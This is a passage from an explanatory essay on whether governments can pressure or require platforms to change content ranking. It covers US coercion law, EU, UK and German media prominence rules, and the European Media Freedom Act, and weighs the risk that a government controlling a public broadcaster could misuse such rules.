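There are good reasons to worry about who would use this power. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The agency was looking into the suppression of opinions, but that August a federal judge blocked its demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

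The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But someone has to sue to enforce that rule, and a platform that quietly adjusts its ranking to stay on good terms with an administration does not want to. The accounts that lose reach may never find out about the adjustment.

### Prominence for broadcasters

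Prominence rules go further than the other instruments because they require companies to make particular content easy to find. Since 2018, EU law has allowed member states to ensure "appropriate prominence" for audiovisual services of general interest. Britain's Media Act 2024 requires certain television platforms to give public-service broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer, a prominent place. These rules mostly govern television menus and don't cover posts in a social feed. Ofcom, the British media regulator, argued in July 2025 that public-service programmes should also be prominent on YouTube, and saw a strong case for legislation.

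Germany's State Media Treaty of 2020 prohibits large social networks from systematically disadvantaging journalistic content without good reason. The ban doesn't guarantee any particular place in a feed, but a newsroom could use it to challenge an unexplained demotion. The European Media Freedom Act added another protection in August 2025. A very large platform must now normally give a recognised outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting its post for breaking the platform's rules.

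The association would struggle to qualify for any of this because it is a campaign group and exists to take sides. To be recognised under the Media Freedom Act, an outlet must declare that it is editorially independent and is subject to a regulator or an accepted code of standards. The association could benefit indirectly if a local broadcaster covered the hearing, but places reserved for broadcasters would also leave less room for its own notice.

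Defining the beneficiaries narrowly helps exclude the propagandists and spammers that a right open to every self-described civic group would attract. But it also makes the rule useful to any government that controls a broadcaster. Poland's public television openly favoured the ruling Law and Justice party before it lost power in 2023. A law requiring feeds to promote public-service media would have shown the broadcaster's bulletins to people who had stopped watching, while groups organising protests against the government would have had no right to the same promotion.
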